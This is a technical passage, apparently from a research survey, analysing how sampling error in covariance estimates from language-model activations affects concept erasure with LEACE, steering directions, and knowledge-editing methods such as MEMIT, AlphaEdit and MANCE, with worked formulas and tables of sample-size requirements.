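The sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over $n$ activations $x$. If $n$ is below the dimension $d$, the activations cannot span the whole space, and $\hat\Sigma y=0$ for every vector $y$ perpendicular to all of them. These vectors form a space of at least $d-n$ dimensions, so $\hat\Sigma$ has at least that many zero eigenvalues and no inverse. *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* (Hartlap, Simon and Schneider, 2006) proves this for astronomers who estimate covariances from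 small sets of simulations, and shows that estimating the mean from the same data adds one more zero eigenvalue.

With 2,000 examples at $d=4{,}096$, the sample covariance matrix has 2,096 zero eigenvalues, or 2,097 if the mean is also estimated, so it shows no variance in just over half of the dimensions. The estimate of total variance is still unbiased, so the nonzero eigenvalues are too large on average. When every true eigenvalue is 1, the nonzero eigenvalues average about 2 and range from 0.19 to 5.9.

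LEACE uses the pseudoinverse here, but the pseudoinverse is a poor estimate of the true inverse. Hartlap and colleagues found in simulations that its bias depends heavily on the true covariance, and they strongly advise against using the pseudoinverse.

For Gaussian data with every true eigenvalue equal to 1, the trace of the pseudoinverse averages $n^2/(d-n-1)$, while the trace of the true inverse is $d$. The formula comes from an $n$ by $n$ matrix in which examples and dimensions swap roles, and which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the sample covariance. With 2,000 examples the estimate is about 0.47 times the true value, and with 4,000 examples it is about 41 times. More data makes the pseudoinverse much worse as $n$ approaches $d$, because the additional nonzero eigenvalues include some very small ones. The estimate improves again only once $n$ is well above $d$.

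### Why the inverse is too large

With more examples than dimensions the inverse exists, but it is too large on average. Taking reciprocals magnifies errors on the low side more than it shrinks errors on the high side. Two eigenvalues of 0.5 and 1.5 average 1, while their reciprocals, 2 and 0.67, average 1.33. For independent Gaussian examples with a known mean, the exact result is

$$E\left[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\right]=\frac{n}{n-d-1}\,\Sigma^{-1}\qquad\text{for } n>d+1 .$$

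If the mean is also estimated, $n-1$ replaces $n$. Hartlap and colleagues took the formula from a statistics textbook and confirmed it in simulations with 60 examples, three covariances and 10,000 repetitions.

The inflation is a form of overfitting. The first diagonal entry of an inverse covariance is 1 divided by the variance left in the first coordinate after predicting it from all the others. In a sample, that prediction is a regression with $d-1$ coefficients fitted to $n$ examples, and it fits noise. If the true remaining variance is 1, the squared residuals sum to $n-d+1$ on average instead of $n$. With 8,192 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the estimated remaining variance is about half the true value, so its reciprocal is about double what it should be. The average of the reciprocal is exactly $n/(n-d-1)$, because the sum of squares follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-d+1$ degrees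 of freedom.

Astronomers correct for this by multiplying the inverse by $(n-d-1)/n$. *Probing the limits of cosmological information from the Lyman-α forest* (2025) describes the corrected inverse as reliable at about 12 samples per dimension. The correction doesn't help with erasure, because the inverse covariance appears in both the numerator and the denominator of LEACE's $q$, so a constant factor cancels. In steering, it changes only the length of the covariance-adjusted direction, which can be offset by changing the steering strength. The correction also assumes a plain sample covariance of Gaussian data. It therefore could not be used in *Euclid* (2026), another cosmology paper, for a covariance that combines two unrelated sample covariances. Adding a constant to the diagonal breaks the assumption too.

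A constant factor cannot remove the random error in a single estimated matrix, and this error does change the edit. The same regression gives its size. Suppose the true covariance is the identity, the mean difference is known exactly, and $\delta$ lies along the first coordinate. Then $\hat\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is proportional to $(1,-\hat b)$, where $\hat b$ holds the $d-1$ regression coefficients. All of these should be zero, but the expected squared length of $\hat b$ is $(d-1)/(n-d)$. The squared cosine with the true direction is therefore

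$$\cos^2\approx\frac{n-d}{n-1}\approx 1-\frac{d}{n}.$$

The same formula holds for any other true covariance if one measures the angle after whitening with that covariance. At $n=2d$, the estimated direction is about 45 degrees from the correct one, even when the mean difference is exact.

### The smallest eigenvalues

The inverse multiplies the component along each eigenvector by $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the sample eigenvalue, and whitening multiplies it by $1/\sqrt\lambda$. If every true eigenvalue is 1 and $n=2d$, as before, the largest sample eigenvalue is 2.91 and the smallest is 0.09. The inverse then gives the direction with the largest eigenvalue about a third of its proper weight, and the direction with the smallest nearly 12 times its proper weight.

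Whitening gives every direction a variance of 1 only on the sample used to fit it. On new data, the variance along each sample eigenvector is $1/\lambda$. The table shows the range of this variance for $d=4{,}096$ and the other two errors of the inverse.

| Examples | Average inverse too large by a factor of | Variance of new data after whitening | Cosine of $\hat\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ with the true direction |
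|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | no finite average | 0.25 to tens of millions | near 0 |
| $2d$ | 2.00 | 0.34 to 11.7 | 0.71 |
| $10d$ | 1.11 | 0.58 to 2.1 | 0.95 |
| $100d$ | 1.01 | 0.83 to 1.2 | 0.995 |

Discarding the small eigenvalues does not fully solve the problem, because sampling error also inflates the leading eigenvalues and rotates their eigenvectors. Boudjemaa, Kalle and colleagues (2025), in *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime*, whitened simulated data from two clusters, with 5,000 examples in 500 dimensions, and kept only the two leading directions. Whitening with the true covariance makes the two cluster means perpendicular. With the sample covariance, the means were still partly aligned, and at higher noise levels, where only one of the two directions could be recovered, they fell on the same line.

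### Effective rank

The law for equal eigenvalues is too pessimistic about some uses of a covariance matrix. Activations usually have a few directions with large variance and many with little, and the effective rank measures this:

$$r=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{\lambda_1},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. If all eigenvalues are equal, $r=d$. If one direction carries nearly all the variance, $r$ is close to 1.

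Let $\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|$ be the largest error in the variance along any unit direction. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, prove that for Gaussian data with a known mean

$$E\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|\;\asymp\;\lambda_1\max\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{n}},\ \frac{r}{n}\right),$$

where $\asymp$ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors. An older bound has $d$ in place of $r$. It is sharp when all eigenvalues are equal but far too large when they decay quickly. The upper half of the new bound also covers many non-Gaussian distributions with light tails.

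The theorem does not specify the constants. With equal eigenvalues, the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law gives an error of $2\sqrt{d/n}+d/n$, so $\lambda_1(2\sqrt{r/n}+r/n)$ is a reasonable rough estimate for other spectra. Suppose the eigenvalues at $d=4{,}096$ are $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\ldots,\tfrac{1}{4096}$. They sum to 8.9, so $r=8.9$. Reducing the error to 10% of $\lambda_1$ then takes about $420r$ examples, or roughly 3,700, compared with 1.7 million if the eigenvalues were equal.

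But this fairly accurate matrix has no inverse, because it was estimated from 3,700 examples in 4,096 dimensions. The bound allows an error of 0.1 in every direction, and all but nine of the true eigenvalues are at most 0.1, so an estimate of zero for nearly all of them would satisfy it. The nine largest eigenvalues make up 32% of the total variance, but their reciprocals make up less than 0.001% of the trace of the inverse. Kereta and Klock (2019) point out in *Estimating covariance and precision matrices along subspaces* that inverting a matrix reverses the order of its eigenvalues, so a low effective rank helps little in estimating the inverse.

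Kereta and Klock also prove a bound for the inverse. For Gaussian data, the error in the inverse, divided by the inverse's largest eigenvalue, is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma)/n}$ once $n$ is large enough. Earlier bounds had an extra factor of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues, which is 4,096 in the example. So very unequal variances do not by themselves increase or reduce the relative error. Every direction in which activations vary adds equally to the rank, however small its variance, and directions in which they never vary add nothing.

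This is a problem for methods that treat the lower part of the spectrum as noise. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (Ettori, 2026) fits the Marchenko–Pastur law to a trained network's activations and keeps only the directions with eigenvalues above the law's upper edge. Applied layer by layer to the language model BERT-base, this removed 81% of the parameters and raised accuracy by an average of 1.8% over three tasks. But Ettori retrained the smaller model after each projection, so the result does not show that an unmodified model could do without the discarded directions. A small sample eigenvalue can also reflect a truly small variance, in which case whitening is right to scale that direction up, but the eigenvalue's size alone is not enough to tell this apart from sampling error.

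### A test on real activations

Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, varied the number of examples behind an inverse covariance in real language models. They studied knowledge editing, which changes a weight matrix so that a model gives a new answer to a factual prompt, for example that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore. One such method, MEMIT, uses a matrix $C$ that sums $xx^\top$ over activations from ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs other inputs as little as possible. For a single fact whose prompt has the activation $k$, the standard identity from the derivation of Fisher's discriminant turns MEMIT's formula into a change of the weights proportional to

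$$\frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{\lambda+k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on preserving other outputs. This is LEACE's $q$ with $k$ in place of $\delta$, apart from the $\lambda$ and the missing subtraction of the mean.

MEMIT's developers computed $C$ from about 44 million tokens. Gupta and colleagues used small multiples of the number of dimensions, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. They also measured how many related facts stayed unchanged. The results for 1,000 single edits were:

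| Examples in $C$ | GPT-J: successful edits | GPT-J: related facts unchanged | Llama-2-7B: successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ | 51% | 50% | 54% |
| $2d$ | 100% | 68% | 73% |
| $3d$ | 100% | 73% | 90% |
| $10d$ | 100% | 75% | 99% |
| 44 million | 100% | 80% | 97% |

At $n=d$ the edits did no better than chance, which fits an inverse dominated by eigenvalues near zero. In GPT-J, $n=2d$ was enough for the edits to succeed, but related facts had still not fully recovered at $n=10d$. A covariance error should have this effect, because it mainly changes what the edit does to other activations. The gap is specific to single edits. With 16 or more facts at a time, MEMIT at $n=2d$ came within two points of the full version on related facts.

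Llama-2-7B needed more data. For small batches, its covariance matrix sometimes had no inverse even with more examples than dimensions, so Gupta and colleagues had to add a small regularisation term. They suggest this happened because the activations were highly correlated, and they recommend $10d$ examples in general. The experiment supports the general pattern, but it does not test the Marchenko–Pastur law itself because they do not report eigenvalues.

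### Different quantities need different sample sizes

How many examples an edit needs depends on which part of the covariance it uses. The table compares two possible spectra of the true covariance at $d=4{,}096$, assuming independent Gaussian examples with a known mean. The figure for the first eigenvector comes from a standard first-order approximation, and the figure for the full matrix uses the rough constants above.

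| Quantity and target accuracy | All eigenvalues equal | Eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance, typical error 10% | 1 | 5 |
| First eigenvector, cosine 0.95 | no unique direction | about 110 |
| Full matrix, largest error 10% of $\lambda_1$ | 1.7 million | about 3,700 |
| Inverse times a fixed vector, cosine 0.95 after true whitening | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| Inverse, at most 10% too large in any direction | 1.9 million | 1.9 million |

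Total variance is easy to estimate because the errors in thousands of coordinates largely average out. With equal eigenvalues, a single example gives it to within about 2%. The decaying spectrum cuts the number of examples needed for the full matrix by a factor of about 460 but doesn't change either requirement for the inverse. A few thousand activations can therefore be enough to find the main directions of variation in a layer of this width. An unregularised LEACE edit or covariance-adjusted direction fitted on the same activations, however, would be mostly sampling error wherever it depends on the inverse.

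## When can estimated eigenvectors and the projections built on them be trusted?

Some edits use only the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. They steer along one eigenvector, or keep some directions of the activation space and delete the rest. An estimated eigenvector can be badly wrong even when its eigenvalue is estimated accurately, because the eigenvector's accuracy depends on how far that eigenvalue is from the others.

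### The gap between eigenvalues

If two directions have exactly the same variance, so does every direction in the plane they span, and the covariance has no unique eigenvectors there. If the two variances are nearly equal, sampling error largely determines which directions in the plane become the estimated eigenvectors.

For Gaussian data the size of this effect comes from a single entry of the matrix. In the coordinates of the true eigenvectors, the sample covariance has an entry for directions $i$ and $j$ that should be zero but has a variance of $\lambda_i\lambda_j/n$. The entry tilts sample eigenvector $i$ toward direction $j$ by an angle of roughly its own size divided by the gap $\lambda_i-\lambda_j$. The expected squared tilt is therefore about

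$$\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{n(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)^2}.$$

With 1,000 examples, sampling error rotates the estimated eigenvectors for two directions within their shared plane by about 3 degrees if the true variances are 10 and 5, and by about 17 degrees if they are 10 and 9. The sample variance along each true direction has a relative error of about 4.5% in both cases.

The total error of an eigenvector is the sum of its tilts toward all other directions. For the eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$, this sum gives the earlier estimate of about 110 examples for the first eigenvector to reach a cosine of 0.95. The tenth needs about 3,900 to reach the same cosine, because its eigenvalue, $\tfrac1{10}$, is so close to the neighbouring $\tfrac19$ and $\tfrac1{11}$.

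The Davis–Kahan theorem gives a guarantee that needs no assumption about the distribution. In a common form, the angle $\theta$ between a true eigenvector and its estimate satisfies

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{2\,\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|}{\text{gap}},$$

where the gap is the distance from the true eigenvalue to its nearest neighbour. The bound covers the worst case, in which the whole error of the covariance acts on this one eigenvector, so it can be very loose. Suppose one direction out of 4,096 has variance 11 and all others have variance 1. With 1,000 examples the covariance error is at least 8.1, since the Marchenko–Pastur edge for the noise is 9.1 instead of 1. The gap is 10, so the bound is at least 1.6, which rules out nothing because a sine is never above 1. The actual sine is about 0.57.

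### Stable subspaces with unstable vectors

Suppose instead that two directions have variances of 11 and 10.9, the rest have variance 1, and $n=10d$. The two sample eigenvectors are then off by roughly 30 degrees within the plane of the true ones, but each tilts out of that plane by only about 6 degrees. A projection that keeps or deletes the whole plane is therefore accurate even though the individual eigenvectors are not. The relevant gap for such a projection is between the smallest eigenvalue inside the subspace and the largest one outside it.

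In *Geometric Fluctuations of the sin Θ Distance in High-Dimensional Principal Subspace Estimation*, Hu, Han and Yang (2026) derive the size of the subspace error, even when eigenvalues inside the subspace are equal. They also show that worst-case bounds can be misleading. In simulations with 500 dimensions and 1,000 examples, they estimated the subspace of the 20 largest eigenvalues and gradually raised 19 of those eigenvalues from about 7 to 24. The true error fell because the stronger directions became easier to find, but two bounds of the Davis–Kahan type rose. Both bounds exceeded 20, the largest value the squared error can take.

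Their theorem requires every eigenvalue in the subspace to be clearly separated from the rest. With noise of variance 1 and $d/n=4.1$, the smallest of these eigenvalues must be above 9.1. An estimated eigenvector begins to carry some information about the true direction at a variance of only about 3.

### The spiked model

The lower threshold comes from the spiked model, in which every direction has variance 1 except one, which has variance $1+s$. When $d$ and $n$ are both large, the largest sample eigenvalue is close to

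$$(1+s)\left(1+\frac{d/n}{s}\right)\qquad\text{if } s>\sqrt{d/n}.$$

At $s=\sqrt{d/n}$ this expression equals $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, which is the Marchenko–Pastur edge for pure noise. Below that point the direction does not stand out from the noise at all, and the top sample eigenvector is nearly perpendicular to it. Above it, the squared cosine between the two is

$$\cos^2\approx\frac{1-\dfrac{d/n}{s^2}}{1+\dfrac{d/n}{s}} .$$

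With $d=4{,}096$ and $n=1{,}000$, the threshold is 2.02. For $s=3$, the formula gives a squared cosine of $(1-0.455)/(1+1.365)=0.23$, which corresponds to an angle of 61 degrees. The table shows the squared cosine for other cases.

| Excess variance $s$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=4{,}096$ ($d$) | $n=40{,}960$ ($10d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

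A value of 0.23 is far better than chance, since a random direction would average $1/4{,}096$. But projecting out the estimated eigenvector would be a poor edit, because it would leave 77% of the true direction's squared length in place.

The sample eigenvalue is also a poor guide to whether the direction is real. At $s=3$ and $n=1{,}000$ it is 9.5, but noise alone produces 9.1, and the true variance is 4. The model assumes independent examples and equal noise in all other directions. Real activations have very unequal variances, so the table applies to them only roughly.

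### The top principal component as a steering direction

Some steering methods take the differences between paired activations, with and without the concept, and use their top principal component instead of their average. The spiked model shows when this works. Suppose each difference is $\delta$ plus noise with variance $v$ in every coordinate. Without centring, the matrix of average products is $vI+\delta\delta^\top$, which is a spike with $s=\|\delta\|^2/v$. In terms of the noise-to-signal ratio $R=dv/\|\delta\|^2$ used earlier for averages, $s=d/R$. With $m$ pairs the formula becomes

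$$\cos^2\approx\frac{1-\dfrac{R^2}{md}}{1+\dfrac{R}{m}} .$$

The formula for the average of the differences has the same denominator but a numerator of 1, so under these assumptions the principal component is never better than the average. At $R=24$, the high value estimated from Braun's data, the principal component is practically as good, because $R^2/d$ is only 0.14. At $R=1{,}000$, the principal component contains no signal until there are more than 244 pairs, and at 244 pairs the average already has a cosine of 0.44.

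Unequal noise is a more serious problem. If the variance of the differences along some unrelated direction exceeds $\|\delta\|^2$, that direction becomes the top principal component, and adding pairs only makes the estimate of it more precise. When $\delta$ is perpendicular to that direction, $R$ must be smaller than the effective rank of the differences to avoid this. With $R=24$ and an effective rank of 10, the top principal component converges to the wrong direction, while the average difference over 250 pairs has a cosine of 0.96 with $\delta$.

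Standard software for principal components subtracts the mean first. If every difference runs from "without" to "with", this subtracts $\delta$ itself. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the labels are still needed to tell which way to steer.

### AlphaEdit's null-space projector

AlphaEdit uses the opposite end of the spectrum. Like MEMIT, it edits facts by changing a weight matrix $W$. The vectors that $W$ multiplies are called keys. If $K_0$ holds the keys of facts that should stay the same, a weight change $D$ leaves them all untouched when $DK_0=0$. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, enforce this in four steps:

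1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of $K_0$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, which is a covariance matrix without the subtraction of the mean.
3. Discard every eigenvector with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and build the projector $P$ onto the rest.
4. Solve for the new facts using only weight changes of the form $DP$, with a penalty on their size.

Keys are wider than the activations between layers. They have 14,336 dimensions in LLaMA3-8B, 16,384 in GPT-J and 6,400 in GPT2-XL, so 100,000 keys give a $d/n$ of 0.14, 0.16 and 0.06. With several times more keys than dimensions, a direction has an eigenvalue of exactly zero only if the model never uses it. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that $K_0K_0^\top$ typically has full rank, so its null space contains only the zero vector. Fang and colleagues note that eigenvalues are rarely exactly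 zero, so they need a cut-off.

The cut-off $\tau$ therefore determines what counts as unused. If the eigenvalues are averages over keys, every direction that $P$ keeps has an average squared component of at most $\tau$, and so

$$\text{average of }\|DPk\|^2\;\le\;\tau\,\|DP\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The edit does change the output for old facts, by an amount that grows with the edit. This bound covers the fitted keys. For new keys at $d/n=0.14$, the variance along a direction can be up to 2.6 times what the sample shows, if the keys are independent.

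Sampling error also mixes eigenvectors across the cut-off, because the eigenvalues rarely have a gap there. This mixing matters less than the Davis–Kahan bound suggests, since swapping a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.009 for one with 0.011 changes the projector but hardly changes the leakage.

Fang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size by computing $K_0$ from smaller shares of the data and then making edits in sequence. Efficacy is the share of successful edits. Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects on which the model still prefers the correct answer. The results for LLaMA3 on the CounterFact benchmark were:

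| Keys | $d/n$ | Efficacy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.14 | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| 50,000 | 0.29 | 97.9% | 63.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.48 | 97.0% | 58.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.72 | 97.5% | 56.9% |
| 10,000 | 1.43 | 95.2% | 56.1% |

With too little data, the model still learns the new facts, but the edits damage other facts, as one would expect from errors in a covariance. The singularity of the matrix doesn't explain this pattern, though. With 10,000 keys, at least 4,336 directions look completely unused only because the sample is too small, yet specificity is almost the same as with 20,000 keys. The fixed cut-off may cause part of the decline. Fang and colleagues define the matrix as a sum over keys, and if their code does not divide by the number of keys, halving the data halves every eigenvalue, so the cut-off treats more directions as unused. The results for the other two models also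 need some caution, because several scores at 20% and 10% of the data are identical to two decimals, which is unlikely for separate runs.

Even with all the keys, specificity after 2,000 edits is well below the unedited model's 89.5%. MEMIT's specificity is lower still, at 51.6%.

### Does the projection do the work?

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, dispute that the projection is what protects old facts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found that only a few dozen directions exceed AlphaEdit's default cut-off, so $P$ is almost the identity matrix. Switching off the projection while keeping the penalty on edit size left efficacy, generalization to paraphrases and specificity nearly unchanged across most of the penalty range they tried. Changing the penalty's strength had a large effect on all three.

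Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. After 1,000 edits, a plain size penalty with no projector gave 99.9% efficacy and 72.2% specificity, compared with 99.8% and 73.3% for AlphaEdit. This makes AlphaEdit's comparison with MEMIT hard to interpret, because AlphaEdit both adds the projector and replaces MEMIT's covariance term with a uniform penalty.

When Yang and colleagues lowered the default cut-off to delete more directions, specificity rose but efficacy and generalization dropped sharply. The deleted directions also carry part of the new fact's key. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise describes how the projection shrinks an edit whenever its key overlaps strongly with heavily used directions.

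Fang and colleagues, however, report that adding the projection to MEMIT and two other editors improved their editing scores by 28% on average and their general abilities by 43%. Their sample-size experiment also suggests that the projector has some effect, since otherwise the number of keys used to compute it should not matter. The two groups made different numbers of edits, and neither result explains the other. Still, switching off one component at a time is the more direct test, and it suggests that the projector adds little at the default setting.

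Liu and colleagues measured this leakage in LLaMA3-8B by tracking how far the outputs for preserved keys moved over 2,000 successive edits. The change grew steadily and was often larger than with MEMIT. Their remedy restores MEMIT's penalty on changes to old facts and periodically recomputes the projector, and it still worked after 10,000 edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) also reports leakage but attributes it to the finite sample of keys, while Liu and colleagues attribute it to the cut-off. Both contribute, but more keys would reduce only the leakage caused by sampling.

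A fixed projector also becomes outdated, because it protects only the facts in the original sample. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEdit*, show that the keys of already edited facts increasingly fall inside the space that AlphaEdit treats as free, and they update the projector after each batch. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main scores on the original three models. Performance held through 3,000 edits, the largest number in the original paper, and declined after about 5,000.

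Low-variance directions may also be unsafe to use. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) edited several facts about the same subject in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a MEMIT-style method. Rewording a prompt as a question or an instruction changed its key only slightly, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.92. The inverse covariance amplified this difference and moved the output by 26.1 on average, which exceeded the new facts' tolerance of 23.3. Replacing the covariance with the identity matrix reduced the movement to 17.4. The experiment did not involve a null-space projector, but AlphaEdit also places its edits in low-variance directions.

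### MANCE's covariance step

One version of *MANCE* adds a second projection after LEACE to remove the remaining differences between the class covariances. It computes the difference between the two sample covariances, $\hat\Sigma_1-\hat\Sigma_0$, and projects out the two eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. Contrastive covariance methods for steering start from a similar matrix.

Two samples from the same distribution also give a nonzero difference. Suppose both classes have the identity as their true covariance and $n/2$ examples each. Every off-diagonal entry of the difference should be zero but has a variance of $2/n+2/n=4/n$, four times as much as in a single covariance from all $n$ examples. The eigenvalues therefore have a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{d/n}$, twice that of a single covariance, although the true difference is zero. Random matrix theory also gives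 their full range, shown here for the sample sizes in *MANCE*:

| Data | $n$ | $d$ | Range of eigenvalues by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest language model | 7,200 | 896 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Largest language model | 7,200 | 5,376 | −4.3 to 4.3 |
| Face images | 1,200 | 768 | −3.9 to 3.9 |

*MANCE* describes the eigenvectors as stable from about 7,000 examples. That can't hold for every model, because the eigenvalues produced by chance depend on $d/n$, and at that sample size they are nearly three times as large for the widest model as for the narrowest. In the widest model, a direction whose variance doubles from one class to the other would be indistinguishable from chance.

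Unequal variances make the selection worse. Along a fixed direction with variance $\lambda$, the difference due to chance is typically $\lambda\sqrt{8/n}$, or 3.3% of $\lambda$ at $n=7{,}200$. A direction with variance 1,000 therefore shows a chance difference of about 33, so it ranks above a direction whose variance really increases from 1 to 10. This makes the step prone to deleting high-variance directions unrelated to the concept.

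Results on held-out data show that the two eigenvectors contain real signal. Over 39 combinations of language model and concept, a nonlinear classifier beat the majority guess by an average of 18.6 percentage points after LEACE and by 8.9 after the extra projection. These averages cover the cases in which accuracy on a control task, such as predicting a person's profession, fell by no more than 3 points. The projection also did more damage to the control task, where accuracy fell by no more than 1 point in 38 of the 39 cases with LEACE alone, but in only 30 with the projection added.

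Deleting more than two eigenvectors did not reduce the leakage further and began to lower accuracy on the control tasks. *MANCE* interprets the later eigenvectors as noise and argues that two directions capture the covariance difference of a two-valued concept. Mathematically, however, the covariances of two classes can differ in any number of directions. Later eigenvectors could also contain real differences too small to stand out at this sample size. Recomputing the eigenvalues after shuffling the labels would show how large they get by chance in the actual activations, whose variances are unequal.

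## How many independent examples does a set of activations contain?

The error formulas so far assume independent examples. Several also assume light tails, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in Gaussian data, and the simplest versions assume equal variance in every direction. Activations from real text violate all three assumptions. The lack of independence matters most for edits fitted on tokens, because a few thousand texts can supply millions of tokens.

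### Tokens from the same text

Suppose $n$ tokens come from $n/m$ independent texts with $m$ tokens each. In the earlier derivation for the error of a mean, the dot products between different examples averaged to zero. For two tokens of the same text they average to $rT$ instead, where $T$ is the total variance and $r$ is the within-text correlation, averaged over all pairs. Each token has $m-1$ such partners, so

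$$E\|\hat\mu-\mu\|^2=\frac{T}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)r\bigr],\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

Survey statisticians call the bracket the design effect, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. At $r=0.1$, 100,000 tokens from 100 texts estimate a mean about as precisely as 991 independent tokens. If $r$ stays at 0.1, making the texts longer barely helps, because each text cannot count for more than $1/r=10$ independent tokens.

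In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the correlation this formula needs. They took activations at two positions in the same text, subtracted the mean, scaled them to an average squared length of 1, and averaged their dot product. Averaging this correlation over all pairs of positions gives $r$. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation falls as the tokens get further apart but levels off above zero, so $r$ does not vanish in long texts. This plateau is higher in deeper layers, and the correlation summed over all distances also grew with depth in the other four models they tested.

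Much of the correlation comes from content that lasts for many tokens. Cagnetta and Acevedo used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features. Within stretches of text where one feature stayed active, removing that feature lowered the correlation by 3% to 13%, while removing a short-lived feature lowered it by less than 1%.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) reports that the activations of 500 earlier tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. This figure is not a value of $r$, because even 500 unrelated vectors would account for 12% of the variance in 4,096 dimensions if all directions had equal variance, and for more if they did not. The paper also reports that the correlations and the number of dimensions in use change with position in the text. Activations at different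 positions are therefore not drawn from a single distribution, and a covariance fitted on short excerpts may not describe later positions in long texts.

The correlation harms a mean difference more for some labels than for others. If the label applies to whole texts, as with positive and negative reviews, the full design effect applies. If the label varies within each text, as parts of speech do, both class means contain roughly the same texts, and most of what the tokens of a text share cancels in the subtraction. The formula also works for groups other than texts. Kuli's 800 speech clips per emotion came from ten speakers, so $m$ is 80 and $r$ is the correlation between clips of the same speaker.

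### LEACE's fitting set

Belrose and colleagues fitted LEACE on $2^{22}$ tokens, which is 1,024 tokens per dimension at $d=4{,}096$. They describe the set by its number of tokens, without a sequence length. The Pythia and LLaMA models they edited read at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so the set contains at least 2,048 excerpts. With excerpts of exactly that length, each from a different text, the effective sample sizes would be:

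| Within-text correlation $r$ | Design effect for a mean | Effective examples for a mean | Effective examples for a variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21 | 195,000 | 3.5 million |
| 0.1 | 206 | 20,400 | 195,000 |
| 0.3 | 615 | 6,800 | 22,600 |

The last column is larger because a variance is an average of squares. If two Gaussian variables have correlation $r$, their squares have correlation $r^2$, so the design effect for the variance along a direction is $1+(m-1)r^2$. At $r=0.1$, the set has about 5 effective examples per dimension for means but 48 for variances.

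Using the effective sample size for a mean in the Marchenko–Pastur law would therefore overstate the error in the estimated covariance. Suppose every true eigenvalue is 1 and every direction has $r=0.1$. Then 90% of the variance is specific to each token and is estimated from millions of tokens. The other 10% is shared by tokens in the same text, so its estimate depends on only 2,048 texts, half as many as there are dimensions. The sample eigenvalues of the shared part alone range from 0 to 5.8 times their true value, but those of the whole matrix range from about 0.9 to 1.5. That range is wider than the 0.94 to 1.06 for independent tokens, but much narrower than the 0.3 to 2.1 for 20,400 independent examples, the effective sample size for the mean.

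Real correlations probably differ between directions. Along a direction that encodes only the topic of a text, $r$ is close to 1, and the 4.2 million tokens count as roughly 2,048 examples for both the mean and the variance. The problem is probably milder in LEACE's experiment because the concept was part of speech, which varies within a text.

For a fixed number of tokens, taking shorter excerpts from more texts gives a larger effective sample size. With 512 tokens from each of 8,192 texts and $r=0.1$, the effective sample size for a mean rises from 20,400 to about 80,500. Cutting the same long documents into more pieces would not help, because the pieces would still be correlated.

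Correlation between tokens can also look like structure between coordinates. Ettori's detector for hallucinated text computes the covariance of about 30 consecutive tokens and treats the distance of its eigenvalues from the Marchenko–Pastur law as one sign of structure. The law assumes independent examples, so correlation between tokens would move the eigenvalues away from it even if the coordinates were unrelated. The detector can still work, because its classifier only requires the spectra of hallucinated and factual text to differ.

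### Attention sinks and very large coordinates

In standard attention, each token distributes a total weight of 1 over itself and the tokens before it, even if none of them is relevant. Much of this weight often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites earlier work in which a gate on the attention output reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Researchers have linked sinks to "massive activations", which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens.

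Such tokens can dominate a covariance matrix. Suppose one token in 512 has an extra component along a fixed direction $u$, and the squared length of this component is 1,000 times the total variance $T$ of the other tokens. The component is then about 32 times as long as a typical deviation from the mean. It adds $1.95\,T$ to the variance along $u$, so the trace nearly triples and the effective rank drops to about 1.5, however many directions the other 511 tokens vary in.

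The total variance is $2.95\,T$, so estimating a mean to the same absolute error takes about three times as many examples. Also, if one class contains 0.1 percentage points more of these tokens than the other, the difference between the class means shifts along $u$ by as much as the ordinary sampling error with 4,000 tokens. Unlike sampling error, this shift does not shrink with more data of the same kind.

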